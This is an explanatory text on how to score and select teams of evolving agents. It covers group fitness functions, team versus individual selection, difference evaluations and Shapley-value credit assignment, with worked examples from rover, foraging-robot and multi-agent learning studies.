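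This holds when each member's score depends only on what that member does. If members can affect one another's scores, the best member's success may be due to the whole group. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models with a reward based on the maximum score. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to earn more reward, rather than evolution. A team earned its reward if at least one agent reached the correct answer, minus a small penalty for the amount of text the team generated.

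Jha and colleagues did not use the sum because it would give larger teams higher fitness just for their size. They did not use the average because it would reward each agent for its own correct answer, so the agents would tend to work alone and then argue until they agreed.

In one task, Jha and colleagues gave each of four agents a private number, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all four. One correct list from any agent was enough, but no agent could write it without the others' numbers. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own list, the success rate was 13%, because sending a number helped only the other agents and many agents stopped sending theirs. In a second task, the agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone, and the two kinds of reward worked about equally well. The experiments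 used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages could change, but the gap in the first task is very large.

### Scores that do not come from the members' scores

Teams A and B have identical individual scores, so any function that aggregates those scores will rate them equally. Yet team A's rovers observed 12 different sites, while team B's all observed the same four. The task score separates the two teams because it takes into account which sites each rover observed, which the individual scores don't record. Team D has the highest sum of individual scores but observed only 11 different sites, so the sum does not pick the best team by the task score. Teams A and E tie on the task score because it does not depend on whether one rover or three did the work.

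Burgin and Eberbach's formula is therefore too narrow for many groups, because it computes G from one number per member. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* defines the group's score more broadly, as a function of the state of the whole system over all time. The sum of the agents' own scores is one example of such a function.

Many task scores still have a simple two-level structure. They combine the members' contributions to each part of the task, then combine the parts. The group score in Agogino and Tumer's rover simulation takes the largest contribution from any rover for each site, since only the closest observation counts, and adds these up over the sites. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) studied such scores in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* to find out when a team of specialists can beat a team whose members all behave alike.

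In a simple example, two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the maximum effort that any agent puts into it, and the team's score is the lower of the two task scores. If each agent specialises in a different task, both tasks score 1, so the team scores 1. If the agents have to behave alike, the best they can do is split their effort equally, and the team scores 0.5. If a task's score is instead the mean effort across agents, the specialists also score 0.5 and have no advantage.

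Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Specialists gain when the rule within each task rewards uneven effort, as the maximum does, and the rule across tasks rewards even results, as the minimum does. If the rule within each task rewards even effort, specialists have no advantage. They then trained four agents on four tasks with all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum, and the advantage of specialists matched the theory in each case. In a simulation where agents moved around to reach goals, the size of the advantage differed, but the theory still predicted which combinations favoured specialists. The choice of aggregating function therefore affects both what kind of team evolves and which team wins.

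Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, gives an extreme case in which every member scores zero alone. Each of 1,024 simulated agents has 20 genes with the value 0 or 1, and an agent is fit on its own only if all 20 are 1. The program puts the agents into groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each gene, at least one member has a 1. This is a maximum over members followed by a minimum over genes. At the start, each gene has a 30% chance of being 1. A lone agent then has all 20 with probability 0.3²⁰, or about 3.5 in 100 billion. For a group of four the probability is much higher:

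(1 − 0.7⁴)²⁰ ≈ 0.004

That is about one successful group among the 256. The program regroups the unsuccessful agents at random up to 20 times per generation, and agents whose group succeeded early are more likely to become parents. In 20 runs, the average number of 1s per agent rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20. Progress slows because a group of agents with 16 each already succeeds 97% of the time. Without groups, the population made no progress. Any function aggregating the individual scores would have had only zeros as input.

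### Groups scored by their sum or by their fittest member

Houghton (2025) compared two aggregating functions in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*. The candidates were rules for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change state together in discrete steps. Each cell had one of three states, and its next state depended on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the next state for each of the 27 combinations, so there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, possible rules.

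Every test started with a single non-empty cell. A rule's fitness was the number of steps before the whole row became empty. Rules that went on forever, or had not stopped after 3,000 steps, scored −1. Good rules are hard to find because changing one entry can turn a long-lasting rule into one that never stops.

The population had 100 rules in 25 groups of four. In one version a group's score was the sum of its members' scores, and in the other it was the maximum, which Houghton calls cooperation. In each generation, the program replaced the lowest-scoring group with offspring of the highest-scoring group. Each offspring took each entry at random from one of two parents, and the program then selected it for mutation with probability 0.75. Houghton ran each version 100 times for 5,000 generations and recorded the fitness of the best single rule.

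| Group score | Median fitness of the best rule |
|---|---|
| Sum of the four members | 48.5 |
| Fittest of the four members | 149 |
| No groups and no breeding, only mutation | 40 |

The difference is larger than it looks, because long-lasting rules are rare. In a sample of ten million random rules, Houghton found about 13 times as many with a fitness above 48.5 as above 149. The version that used the sum had levelled off by generation 5,000, but the version that used the maximum was still improving, and its median reached 276.5 in 18 longer runs of 12,500 generations.

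Houghton attributes this to diversity. Under the maximum, one fit rule protects its three group mates from removal, so the population keeps unusual rules that may later prove useful. In a typical run with the sum, 97 of the 100 rules ended with the same fitness of 52, while in one with the maximum, only 29 shared the top fitness of 167.

The maximum has another advantage besides diversity, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Suppose one group's rules score 149, 1, 1 and 1, while every other group has four rules that score 50. Under the sum, the first group scores 152 and the others score 200, so the program removes the group that contains the best rule. This cannot happen under the maximum, because the group with the best rule always has the highest score. The maximum therefore acts as elitism for the best individual, whose fitness Houghton measured.

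The rules also never affect one another's fitness, because the program tests each one alone. Rules in the same group share only their protection from removal and, if their group has the highest score, the chance to breed. The group score is a way to find one good rule, and the experiment shows that scoring groups can help even a user who wants a single answer. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the maximum for a team whose members must work together, and Houghton did not report which version produced better groups as a whole.

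### Three places for the group score

Agogino and Tumer distinguish three ways an algorithm can use G once a designer has chosen it. These differ in what evolves and what score it receives.

In the first, each genome describes a whole team, and G is the fitness of that genome. This is also the simplest way to satisfy the corrected version of Theorem 7.1: the program proposes a new team, computes G and keeps the new team only if it is no worse. Selection then acts on exactly what the user wants. The drawback is the size of the genome. Each of Agogino and Tumer's rovers has a small neural network with eight inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs, so the number of connection weights is:

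8 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 100

Encoding the networks of ten rovers in one genome takes 1,000 weights, and the 30 rovers of the main experiments would need 3,000. Agogino and Tumer dismiss this approach for most problems by argument, without testing it. They also assume that the rovers have different networks, since a team of clones would need only 100 weights.

The second way is to give each rover its own population of networks and use G as every network's fitness. Each search then covers only 100 weights, but G also depends on what the other rovers do, and they are changing too. In Agogino and Tumer's program, each rover has ten networks. Every 15 time steps, it picks its best network with 90% probability and a random one otherwise, mutates it, tries it out and puts it back with a new score. The rover then deletes its worst network. With 30 rovers, the chance that none of the other 29 makes a random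 pick is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A network is therefore almost never tested with the same partners twice, and its score may depend more on them than on the network itself.

The rovers also need enough information to compute G. In one experiment, Agogino and Tumer limited how far rovers could detect one another in an area 75 units wide. Rovers that estimated G from what they could detect did worse than individually scored rovers unless their detection range exceeded 20 units. With a shorter range, an action could raise a rover's estimate of G while lowering the true value of G.

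In the third way, each rover again has its own population, but its networks receive a separate score designed for that rover. G remains the standard that this score has to serve. Individual fitness is one such score, and it failed when two rovers both went to the more valuable site. Difference evaluations, which score a rover by how much worse the group would do without it, are another. The most important requirement for the separate score is alignment, which means that any change by one rover that raises its own score also raises G. Burgin and Eberbach's model also fits here, because each of its algorithms selects by its own measure while G determines when they stop, but the model does not require the two to be aligned.

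## Should selection act on teams or on their members?

A group score ranks teams but doesn't determine which genomes to copy. The program can take parents from the highest-scoring teams, or it can take the highest-scoring robots regardless of their teams. The better choice depends on whether the members of a team share a genome. In a 2009 experiment, Waibel and colleagues therefore evolved teams of clones and teams of robots with different genomes, selected each kind by individual scores and by team scores, and compared the four combinations on three tasks.

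### Ten robots and three foraging tasks

The simulated robots were 2 cm wide, had two wheels and worked in teams of ten in a square arena with 50 cm sides. They earned points by moving tokens to a strip along a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two robots.

| Task | Tokens | Points for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six small | 1 to the robot that brought it in |
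| 2 | Four large | 1 to every member of the team, whether or not it helped |
| 3 | Six small and four large | Small tokens as in task 1, large ones as in task 2 |

Task 1 needs no cooperation, and task 2 requires it. In task 3, cooperation also puts a robot at a disadvantage within its team. Suppose two robots bring in a large token while a third brings in a small one. The large token gives all ten team members 1 point each, and the small one gives the third robot another point. The third robot ends with 2 points, while the two that cooperated have 1 each. The team as a whole gains 10 points from the large token and only 1 from the small one.

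Each population had 100 teams. In every generation, the program ran each team ten times for three minutes, with random starting positions, and averaged the results. A team's score was the sum of its members' scores. The program picked parents with a probability proportional to their own scores or their teams' scores, and replaced the whole population with their offspring. Waibel and colleagues did 20 runs of 300 generations for each combination on each task, then tested the best final team from each run another 1,000 times. The table compares the team scores, and combinations with the same entry for a task did not differ significantly.

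| Genomes in a team | Selection | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Individual | Middle | Best | Best |
| Identical | Team | Middle | Best | Best |
| Different | Individual | Best | Lower | Lower |
| Different | Team | Worst | Lower | Lower |

On task 2, the best teams of clones scored up to 70% higher than the best teams whose members had different genomes. On task 3, teams whose members had different genomes scored similarly under individual and team selection. Under individual selection, the robots collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones, whereas under team selection they collected a greater share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as the clones did.

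### Where the two levels of selection coincide

For clones, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task. This follows from the way the program picked parents. Let f₁ to f₁₀ be the scores of ten clones, F their team's score and T the total score of the whole population. If the program selects individuals, the chance that it picks one of these ten clones is the left side of this equation, and if it selects teams, the chance that it picks their team is the right side:

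(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀) / T = F / T

The two are equal because F is the sum of the members' scores. All ten clones carry the same genome, so it doesn't matter which of them becomes the parent.

Other selection rules can break this equality. Suppose one clone in a team scores 10 and the other nine score nothing, while every clone in another team scores 2. The second team has twice the total, but a program that copies only the highest-scoring individuals would copy the first team's genome. Waibel and colleagues checked this by selecting only the best 30% of the population, and again found no significant difference between individual and team selection on any task.

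When the robots in a team have different genomes, team selection picks a team according to its score and then takes one of its members at random. In the earlier example of two teams of ten, one robot collects six objects and its teammates none, while every robot in the other team collects one. If these teams are the whole population, individual selection picks the best robot with probability 6/16, or 37.5%. Team selection picks it with probability 6/16 × 1/10, or 3.75%, and picks each robot in the other team with a higher probability, 6.25%.

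The program also broke up successful teams, which removes much of the reason for selecting teams. It chose two parent teams separately for each new robot, so the ten members of a new team could descend from twenty different teams. The poor results for this combination are therefore evidence against selecting teams and then scattering their members, but they provide little evidence about methods that copy a whole team.

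### What the control runs explained

Waibel and colleagues suspected that teams with different genomes had done best on task 1 because the program tested more genomes. A population of 1,000 robots contains 1,000 genomes if all the robots differ, but only 100 if each team of ten consists of clones. They therefore reduced the population with different genomes to 100 robots, and ran each team of clones once per generation instead of ten times. Both programs then tested 100 genomes per generation, with ten robot trials for each. Individual selection on different genomes now did no better than either kind of selection on clones. Its earlier advantage had come from testing more genomes, and the robots gained nothing from having teammates with different genomes.

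On tasks 2 and 3, the same correction did not close the gap between clones and teams with different genomes. The shared points were another possible cause. If every member gets a point for a large token, a robot that did nothing scores as much from that token as the robots that moved it, so individual selection cannot favor the robots that moved it. In further runs, the researchers gave 5 points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, instead of 1 point to each of the ten members, so the team still earned 10 points.

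With both corrections, individual selection on different genomes clearly beat team selection on different genomes, but the clones did better than either. Waibel and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder to evolve among different robots, because a clone works only with copies of itself, while a robot in a mixed team has to work with nine different partners that change every generation. This is plausible, but none of the control runs tested it, and they could not show whether the variety of partners or their replacement did more harm.

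Another experiment shows that the wrong scores can quickly undo cooperation. For 300 generations of task 3, Waibel and colleagues applied individual selection to robots with different genomes and gave 5 points to each robot that moved a large token. The robots learned to collect a greater share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then went back to giving every member 1 point for each large token. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a greater share of the small tokens, and the team score had fallen significantly.

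Waibel and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about who had contributed. The change also altered the incentives. Previously, a robot gained five times as much from moving a large token as from moving a small one. Afterwards, moving a large token gave it no advantage over its teammates, but moving a small one still did. Robots that preferred small tokens therefore spread even as the average score fell. Some large tokens still reached the nest because the robots' simple neural networks could not reliably distinguish the two sizes.

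Waibel and colleagues recommend teams of clones as a safe choice when it is hard to estimate how much cooperation a task needs. They suggest using many teams, because clones test fewer genomes and the search may settle too early on a mediocre one. An earlier experiment on the evolution of communication among robots with different bodies and sensors pointed to similar guidelines. But none of the three foraging tasks rewarded specialisation, and ten identical robots could do each of them well. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that they did not test teams of related but non-identical robots.

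### Specialists from one genome

A task can reward specialists even under a scoring rule that seems neutral. In the theory of Amir and colleagues, specialists gain nothing when a task's score is the mean effort agents put into it and agents can divide their effort freely. But a robot often has to do one job or another. Suppose ten robots must each choose one of two tasks, and the team's score is the lower of the two task scores. If all ten choose the same task, the other task scores 0, so the team does too. If five choose each task, the mean effort on each is 0.5, so the team scores 0.5.

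Robots with identical genomes can still divide up work if they respond to their circumstances. Leopardi and colleagues note that Eliseo Ferrante and others had already evolved clones that shared the task of moving objects down a slope to a nest, although those robots chose among simple behaviours programmed in advance. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of giving agents different neural networks disappeared as the agents were able to observe more of their surroundings. With enough information, agents with the same network can behave differently in different positions.

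A more direct solution is to put several controllers in one genome. Each robot uses only its own part, much as cells with the same DNA become skin or muscle. Selection acts on the whole team, and the program copies the controllers together, so a good combination survives. Waibel and colleagues count such teams as genetically homogeneous, although their members can behave very differently.

van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, evolved a genome of this kind for 20 simulated robots. It had 36 numbers, 18 for each of two neural networks. Ten robots used the first network and ten used the second. Only the final layer of each network evolved, while the rest kept its random starting values, which made the search space much smaller.

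The robots had to find the brightest spot in an arena 30 metres wide, starting 12 metres from that spot. Each robot could measure the light where it stood, and the distance and relative heading of its nearest neighbour on each of four sides. It had no memory and sent no messages, so it could not work out on its own which way the light grew brighter. The swarm's score was the average brightness at the robots' positions over ten minutes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not reward specialisation or distinguish between the two groups.

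Van Diggelen and colleagues evolved populations of 30 genomes for 100 generations in ten runs. They then took the best genome and varied how many robots used each network. The table gives the average score over 60 tests of each arrangement.

| Starting distance from the centre | All use network 1 | Half use each | All use network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 6 m | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
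| 9 m | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 12 m | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 15 m | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The groups had evolved different behaviour. Robots with network 2 aligned their movement more closely, which helped the swarm in dim light far from the centre. Robots with network 1 were better at occupying the bright area once they were there, while those with network 2 circled it at a distance. A mixed swarm did best from 9 and 12 metres, but near the centre a swarm using only network 1 did slightly better.

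The researchers used this pattern to write a rule that let each robot switch networks. A robot always used network 1 in bright light, used it with probability 0.75 in moderate light, and with probability 0.5 in dim light. Over six tests with different swarm sizes and light patterns, the average score rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The improvement was significant for each swarm size, but not for any of the three new light patterns on its own.

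These results show that selection on a single team score can produce specialists without a designer defining their jobs, but not that two networks are better than one. When all 20 robots used the same network, that network was half of a genome evolved for a mixed swarm. Van Diggelen and colleagues did not evolve a swarm of clones for the whole task, which would have been a fairer comparison.

Copying a whole team also raises the question of how two teams should breed. One option is to exchange entire agents between them. Lichocki, Wischmann and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Team Compositions by Agent Swapping*, found limitations in both methods they examined, one that restricts which agents can change places and one that lets them swap freely. If a team has one dropper and one collector, for example, free swapping can produce a team with two droppers, but only letting agents replace others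 in the same position makes it harder to change the number of each kind.

### How many kinds of robot?

Van Diggelen and colleagues fixed in advance two kinds of robot, in equal numbers. *SwarmCoDe* describes an algorithm that evolves both the number of kinds and their proportions. Each genome describes a robot's body and behaviour, and the program regroups similar genomes into species in every generation. Each genome also has a gene that affects how many copies of its robot go into the swarm, so a population of 50 genomes can specify a swarm of 200 robots.

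The simulated robots collected packages, and the researchers varied how many kinds of robot the job needed. In the simplest version, every package needed a pincer. In another, some needed a suction cup instead. The most complex version had four roles, because it also had heavy packages near the base, which suited large robots, and light ones farther away, which suited small robots. Over ten runs of each version, the best swarms had one species for one role, two for two roles and an average of 4.8 for four roles. Extra species cost nothing in these runs, so some swarms kept two that did much the same job. When the researchers charged $500 for each different design, swarms with smaller budgets had fewer species.

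Cooperative coevolution with a fixed number of separate populations did best with two populations when there were two roles and with four when there were four. The new algorithm performed about as well as the best fixed setup in each case. Its main benefit is that a designer doesn't have to guess how many kinds of robot a task needs.

Selection in this algorithm combines a team score with a check on the individual. Each candidate receives its swarm's score, but the program cuts that score to a quarter if the swarm does no better with the candidate than without it. With a team score alone, a useless member of a good swarm would still score well. In the four-role task, the best swarms scored clearly lower without the check.

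Specialisation also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Leopardi and colleagues, pairs of generalists beat pairs of specialists at carrying objects to a nest. The researchers point out that splitting a fixed amount of testing between two jobs leaves less for each. The specialists also had to find and grasp every object twice, once at the source and once in the storage area, and a failure by either robot held up the other.

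The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialists. Every run tested 100 genomes in each of 100 generations, but a test lasted four minutes for a generalist and one minute for a specialist. A generalist run simulated about 40,000 minutes, while a dropper run and a collector run together simulated about 20,000. The specialists also evolved alone, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with selection on the pair's score, though it is still a good reason not to assume that specialists will win.

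### Giving each agent both kinds of score

Selection can use more than one score. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) gave simulated predators individual objectives, team objectives or both. Three predators had to catch two prey on a 100 by 100 grid that wrapped around at the edges, so there were no corners to trap the prey in. Each prey fled from the nearest predator, and if the predators simply chased it, they all usually went in circles. To succeed, a team needed one predator to block the prey's path while the others drove the prey towards it.

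Each of the three predators came from its own population, and the program tested every candidate in ten random teams. The individual objectives were the number of prey that the predator caught itself and its final distance from each prey. The team objectives were the number of prey the whole team caught and the predators' average distance from each prey. The program ranked one candidate above another if the first was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so it did not have to add the objectives together or set weights for catches relative to distance.

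Rollins and Schrum ran each version 30 times for 300 generations. With ordinary neural networks, predators with only team objectives caught significantly fewer prey than those with only individual objectives or those with both kinds. The latter two groups did almost equally well and caught nearly all the prey. This seems at first to contradict the idea that a team task needs a team score.

The team distance objective may be the cause, as Rollins and Schrum suspect. Suppose two predators end up 2 squares from a prey while a blocker waits 40 squares away. The team's average distance is 44/3, or about 14.7, and all three predators receive this poor score. If the blocker joins the chase and ends up 2 squares away too, the average falls to 2, even if the prey is more likely to escape. With individual distances, the blocker's position does not affect the other two predators' scores. A blocker also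 competes only with other candidates in its own population, which gives its behaviour more time to develop.

The individual objectives partly rewarded team success. Once any predator caught a prey, the distance to that prey counted as zero for all three predators, which is the best possible score, so a blocker benefited from helping a teammate make a catch. The experiment compares a useful individual score that includes some team success with a team score that discourages blocking, so it is weak evidence for individual selection in general.

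Rollins and Schrum also tried networks with two sets of outputs, where evolution determined when the network used each. The predators tended to use one set to surround or block the prey and the other to chase it. With these networks, all three versions caught nearly all the prey, so the team objectives were no longer at a disadvantage. A more flexible controller made up for a poor fitness function here, though the researchers note that they tested only one task and one set of objectives.

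### Learning from one score and selecting on another

Teams may score too rarely for the team score to guide a search. If a team gets a point only when several robots reach the same place together, almost all random teams score zero, and selection has no basis for choosing between them. Agents can learn more easily from an individual score for getting closer to the place, but they may learn the wrong behaviour. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019), agents learn basic skills from their individual rewards, and evolution selects teams by the team score.

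The MERL method keeps a population of whole teams. One neural network controls each team, with shared early layers and a separate set of outputs for each agent. Evolution selects, recombines and mutates these networks according to the team score. MERL also trains another network of the same kind by reinforcement learning, making many small changes to increase the agents' individual rewards. It regularly copies this network into the population in place of the weakest team. The copy then competes on the team score like any other team, so selection removes skills that do not help the team.

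In a simple example, two rovers have to visit two sites. The first rover can reach either, but the second has only enough fuel to reach site 2, which is also the closer one for the first rover. The individual reward is higher the closer a rover is to its nearest site, so it draws both rovers to site 2. The team needs the first rover to go to site 1. Khadka and colleagues compared four methods:

- Reinforcement learning on the team reward alone learned nothing useful, because the reward was too rare.
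- Reinforcement learning on a mixture of the two rewards taught the first rover to navigate, but it went to site 2.
- Evolution on the team reward alone also settled on site 2, since random changes were much more likely to produce that behaviour than the right one.
- MERL learned to navigate from the individual reward and used evolution to find the right division of the sites.

In larger tests, a site counted only if a set number of rovers reached it at the same time. MERL beat the other methods at all three settings shown, which required one, three and seven rovers per site. The other methods got worse quickly when a site needed more than three. Mixing the two rewards did not work in the harder versions, whatever the weight on the team reward. Rovers trained on a mixture could find their way to sites but did not form groups.

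The individual reward did not always help. In a task where agents had to reach a target while an opponent pushed them away, evolution on the team score alone did slightly better than MERL. Selection discarded almost all the networks that MERL copied into the population in this task. Training those networks used some computation but did little lasting damage, because selection still depended only on the team score. Each result is an average of only five runs, although the differences in the rover task were large.

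MERL also weakens the objection that a whole team's genome is too large to evolve. Sharing the early layers makes the network smaller than a set of separate ones, and reinforcement learning provides useful starting points that random mutation would rarely find. Agogino and Tumer's argument that whole-team evolution is impractical still applies to searches that use neither.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave each agent two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that adjusted the reward it learned from. They selected action networks by the individual's own return and reward networks by the group's total return. The five agents in each game had different action networks but shared one reward network, which raised or lowered their rewards based on how much each agent had recently earned.

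In one game, agents collected apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted water source. Cleaning earned nothing, so an agent did better by leaving it to others. Without reward networks, the agents' total return fell to about zero, because nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow. Giving each agent its own reward network, selected on its own return, did not help when the program chose partners at random. With a shared reward network, the agents kept the water clean and did about as well as agents with a hand-designed reward rule. In another game, where picking apples too fast stopped them from growing back, separate reward networks helped a little and a shared one helped much more.

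This arrangement resembles a team of clones, but only the agents' motives are identical; their skills can differ, and the program can still select the most skilful individuals. Sharing the network may matter more than using a group score. If the program had credited the shared network with each agent's return separately, those credits would have added up to the group's total, as the scores of clones did in the foraging experiment. Wang and colleagues did not test a shared network with any other kind of selection, so it is unknown how much sharing and the group score each contributed. The agents also had exact information about one another's rewards, which robots outside a simulation would rarely have.

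## How can a group's score be divided among its members?

Giving every member the group's score G directs each search at the right goal, but it mixes the effect of one member with the effects of all the others. The simplest case shows how serious this is. Suppose G is the sum of N members' contributions, which vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. The variance of G is then Nσ², and the correlation between one member's contribution xᵢ and the group's score is:

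corr(xᵢ, G) = σ² / (σ × σ√N) = 1/√N

This is 0.32 for ten members and 0.10 for a hundred.

A low correlation makes selection unreliable. Suppose one genome contributes one standard deviation more than another, and a program tests each genome once, with different partners each time, and keeps the one whose group scores higher. If contributions are normally distributed, the program keeps the better genome 59% of the time in groups of ten and 53% of the time in groups of a hundred. Averaging over several tests helps, but the program needs 11 times as many tests with groups of a hundred as with groups of ten to choose equally well.

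Credit assignment means working out how much each member contributed to the group's score. If the group's score is the sum of individual scores xᵢ, member i's contribution is xᵢ. The contribution is harder to find when the value of one member's behaviour depends on what the others do.

### Alignment and sensitivity

Agogino and Tumer judge a member's score by two properties, alignment and sensitivity. Let z be the state of the whole system and gᵢ(z) the score of agent i. The degree of alignment between gᵢ and G is:

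F = ∫∫ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] dz′ dz / ∫∫ dz′ dz

Here z′ is a state that differs from z only in the state of agent i, and u is 1 if the number in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when both scores rise or both fall. F is therefore the share of agent i's possible changes that move its own score and the group's score in the same direction.

In the earlier example, two rovers choose between site A, worth 10, and site B, worth 6, and the group's score counts each site once. A rover that moves from A to B lowers its individual score from 10 to 6. The group's score rises from 10 to 16 if the other rover is at A, and falls from 16 to 6 if the other rover is at B. The two scores move in the same direction in one of the two cases, so F is 0.5.

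Sensitivity compares an agent's influence on its own score with everyone else's influence on it:

λ(z) = E[ |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with agent i as in z′)| / |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′ with agent i as in z)| ]

In this formula, z′ can be any other state of the system, and E is the average over such states. The numerator is the change in agent i's score when only agent i changes. The denominator is the change in agent i's score when all the other agents change and agent i does not.

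A purely individual score has infinite sensitivity, because the denominator is zero, but it can be badly aligned with the group's score, G. Giving every member G as its score ensures perfect alignment, but sensitivity then falls as the group grows.

### Difference evaluations

A difference evaluation, written D, is the group's score minus the score it would have had with one member removed or replaced by a fixed default:

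Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

The term z₋ᵢ is the part of the state that agent i does not affect, and cᵢ is the default that takes its place. Suppose agent i changes its behaviour and the state goes from z to z′. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's behaviour, so it is the same before and after the change and cancels out:

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z)

D therefore rises or falls by exactly as much as G, whatever the default. Cook and Tumer (2022) prove alignment in *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams* by showing that D and G have the same derivative with respect to the agent's behaviour. The subtraction above also covers sudden changes, such as a move from one site to another.

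When both rovers are at A, the group scores 10 and would still score 10 if either one were removed, so D is 0 for each. If one moves to B, the group scores 16. It would score 6 without the rover at A and 10 without the rover at B, so D is 10 for the rover at A and 6 for the rover at B. The move raises both the moving rover's D and the group's score by 6, and moving back would lower both by 6.

A different default changes the scores but not the gain from moving. Suppose the default is a rover at B instead of no rover. When both rovers are at A, each has a D of 10 − 16 = −6. If one moves to B, its D becomes 0, so it still gains 6.

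D usually has higher sensitivity than G, but not always. Suppose rover 1 is at A and rover 2 is at B, and they swap places in the alternative state. Rover 1's sensitivity ratio is 10/6, or 1.67, under G and 10/10, or 1, under D. Now add a third rover, far away, that collects 20 in the original state and nothing in the alternative. The ratio for G falls to 10/26, or 0.38, while the ratio for D stays at 1 because the third rover's 20 points appear in both terms of D and cancel out. D therefore removes the effects of distant teammates, but not of those whose work overlaps with the agent's own.

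The proof of alignment also requires the subtracted term to be independent of the agent. If teammates react to agent i, their recorded movements partly reflect what it did, and deleting only agent i's path from the record does not remove this influence. Running the simulation again without agent i would remove it, but this would require an extra run for every agent. Agogino and Tumer's rovers sense one another, and the program computes D from their recorded positions, so D's alignment is only approximate.

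In some teams, much of an agent's contribution is its effect on other agents. *COSAC* (2026) describes a method that credits each agent in a sequence for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents that act after it.

### A fair share can be a bad incentive

D does not divide the group's score into shares. When both rovers are at A, their D scores add up to 0, although the group scored 10. The Shapley value, a standard solution from cooperative game theory, does divide it. Suppose the members join the group one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the score rises when it joins. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

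φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [G(S ∪ {i}) − G(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other members, n is the number of members in the group, and |S| is the number in S. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) explains, this is the only division that satisfies a standard set of fairness conditions. Members that contribute equally get equal credit, a member that contributes nothing gets none, and the credits add up to the total.

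Suppose site B is worth 4 instead of 6. If both rovers are at A, whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. If one rover is at B, it adds 4 whether it joins first or second.

| Positions of the rovers | Group score G | Individual scores | Shapley values | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| One at A, one at B | 14 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |

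A rover that moves from A to B raises the group's score by 4, but the rover's own Shapley value falls from 5 to 4, so selection on Shapley values would favour staying at A. If site B had its original value of 6, the move would raise the rover's Shapley value from 5 to 6, and selection would favour moving. The fair share is therefore a good incentive here only if site B is worth more than half as much as site A.

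The Shapley value goes wrong because it gives a rover partial credit for what it would have contributed if the other rover were absent. That is reasonable for dividing a reward fairly after the work is done, but evolution needs a score that shows which change would improve the group as it stands. Dividing G equally would be aligned and add up to the total, but each member's share, G/n, would have the same noise problem as G.

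The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. *AEL* (2026), which describes a method for improving an AI agent's planner, tools and memory, has to score only 2³ = 8 combinations of these three parts. Thirty rovers have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, while D needs 31 scores, one for the whole group and one with each rover removed. In *Cooperative Co-Evolution and Adaptive Team Composition for a Multi-Rover Resource Allocation Problem*, Fontbonne, Maudet and Bredeche (2022) add that computing the Shapley value exactly requires being able to replay the task with different combinations of members.

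The core, another idea from cooperative game theory, is the set of divisions that give every subgroup at least as much as it could earn alone. When both rovers are at A, no such division exists, because each could earn 10 alone and there are only 10 points to share. The usual remedy is to allow the smallest shortfall that makes a division possible, which here gives each rover 5. A rover that moved to B, which is worth 4, would get only 4, so this rule has the same flaw as the Shapley value.

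*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) reports consistent improvements from such a rule in several simulated games and control tasks. The method divides an "advantage" (how much better an action is than expected) instead of the raw score, so the rover example does not apply to it directly. It samples subgroups to save computation, using 10 to 25 of the 30 possible subgroups in a test with five agents.

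### Thirty rovers and three kinds of score

Agogino and Tumer compared G, individual scores and D in their simulation of rovers observing sites. Their group score is:

G = Σₜ Σⱼ Vⱼ / minᵢ δ(Lⱼ, Lᵢₜ)

Vⱼ is the value of site j, Lⱼ is its position and Lᵢₜ is the position of rover i at time t. The function δ is the squared distance between the rover and the site, with a lower bound of 25 so that a rover very close to a site does not get an enormous score. The manuscript defines δ as the minimum of the squared distance and the bound, but a lower bound requires the maximum. With the minimum, rovers 20 and 60 units from a site would score the same, and a rover at the site would cause a division by zero. *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution* (Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer, 2020) uses the maximum in its version of the problem.

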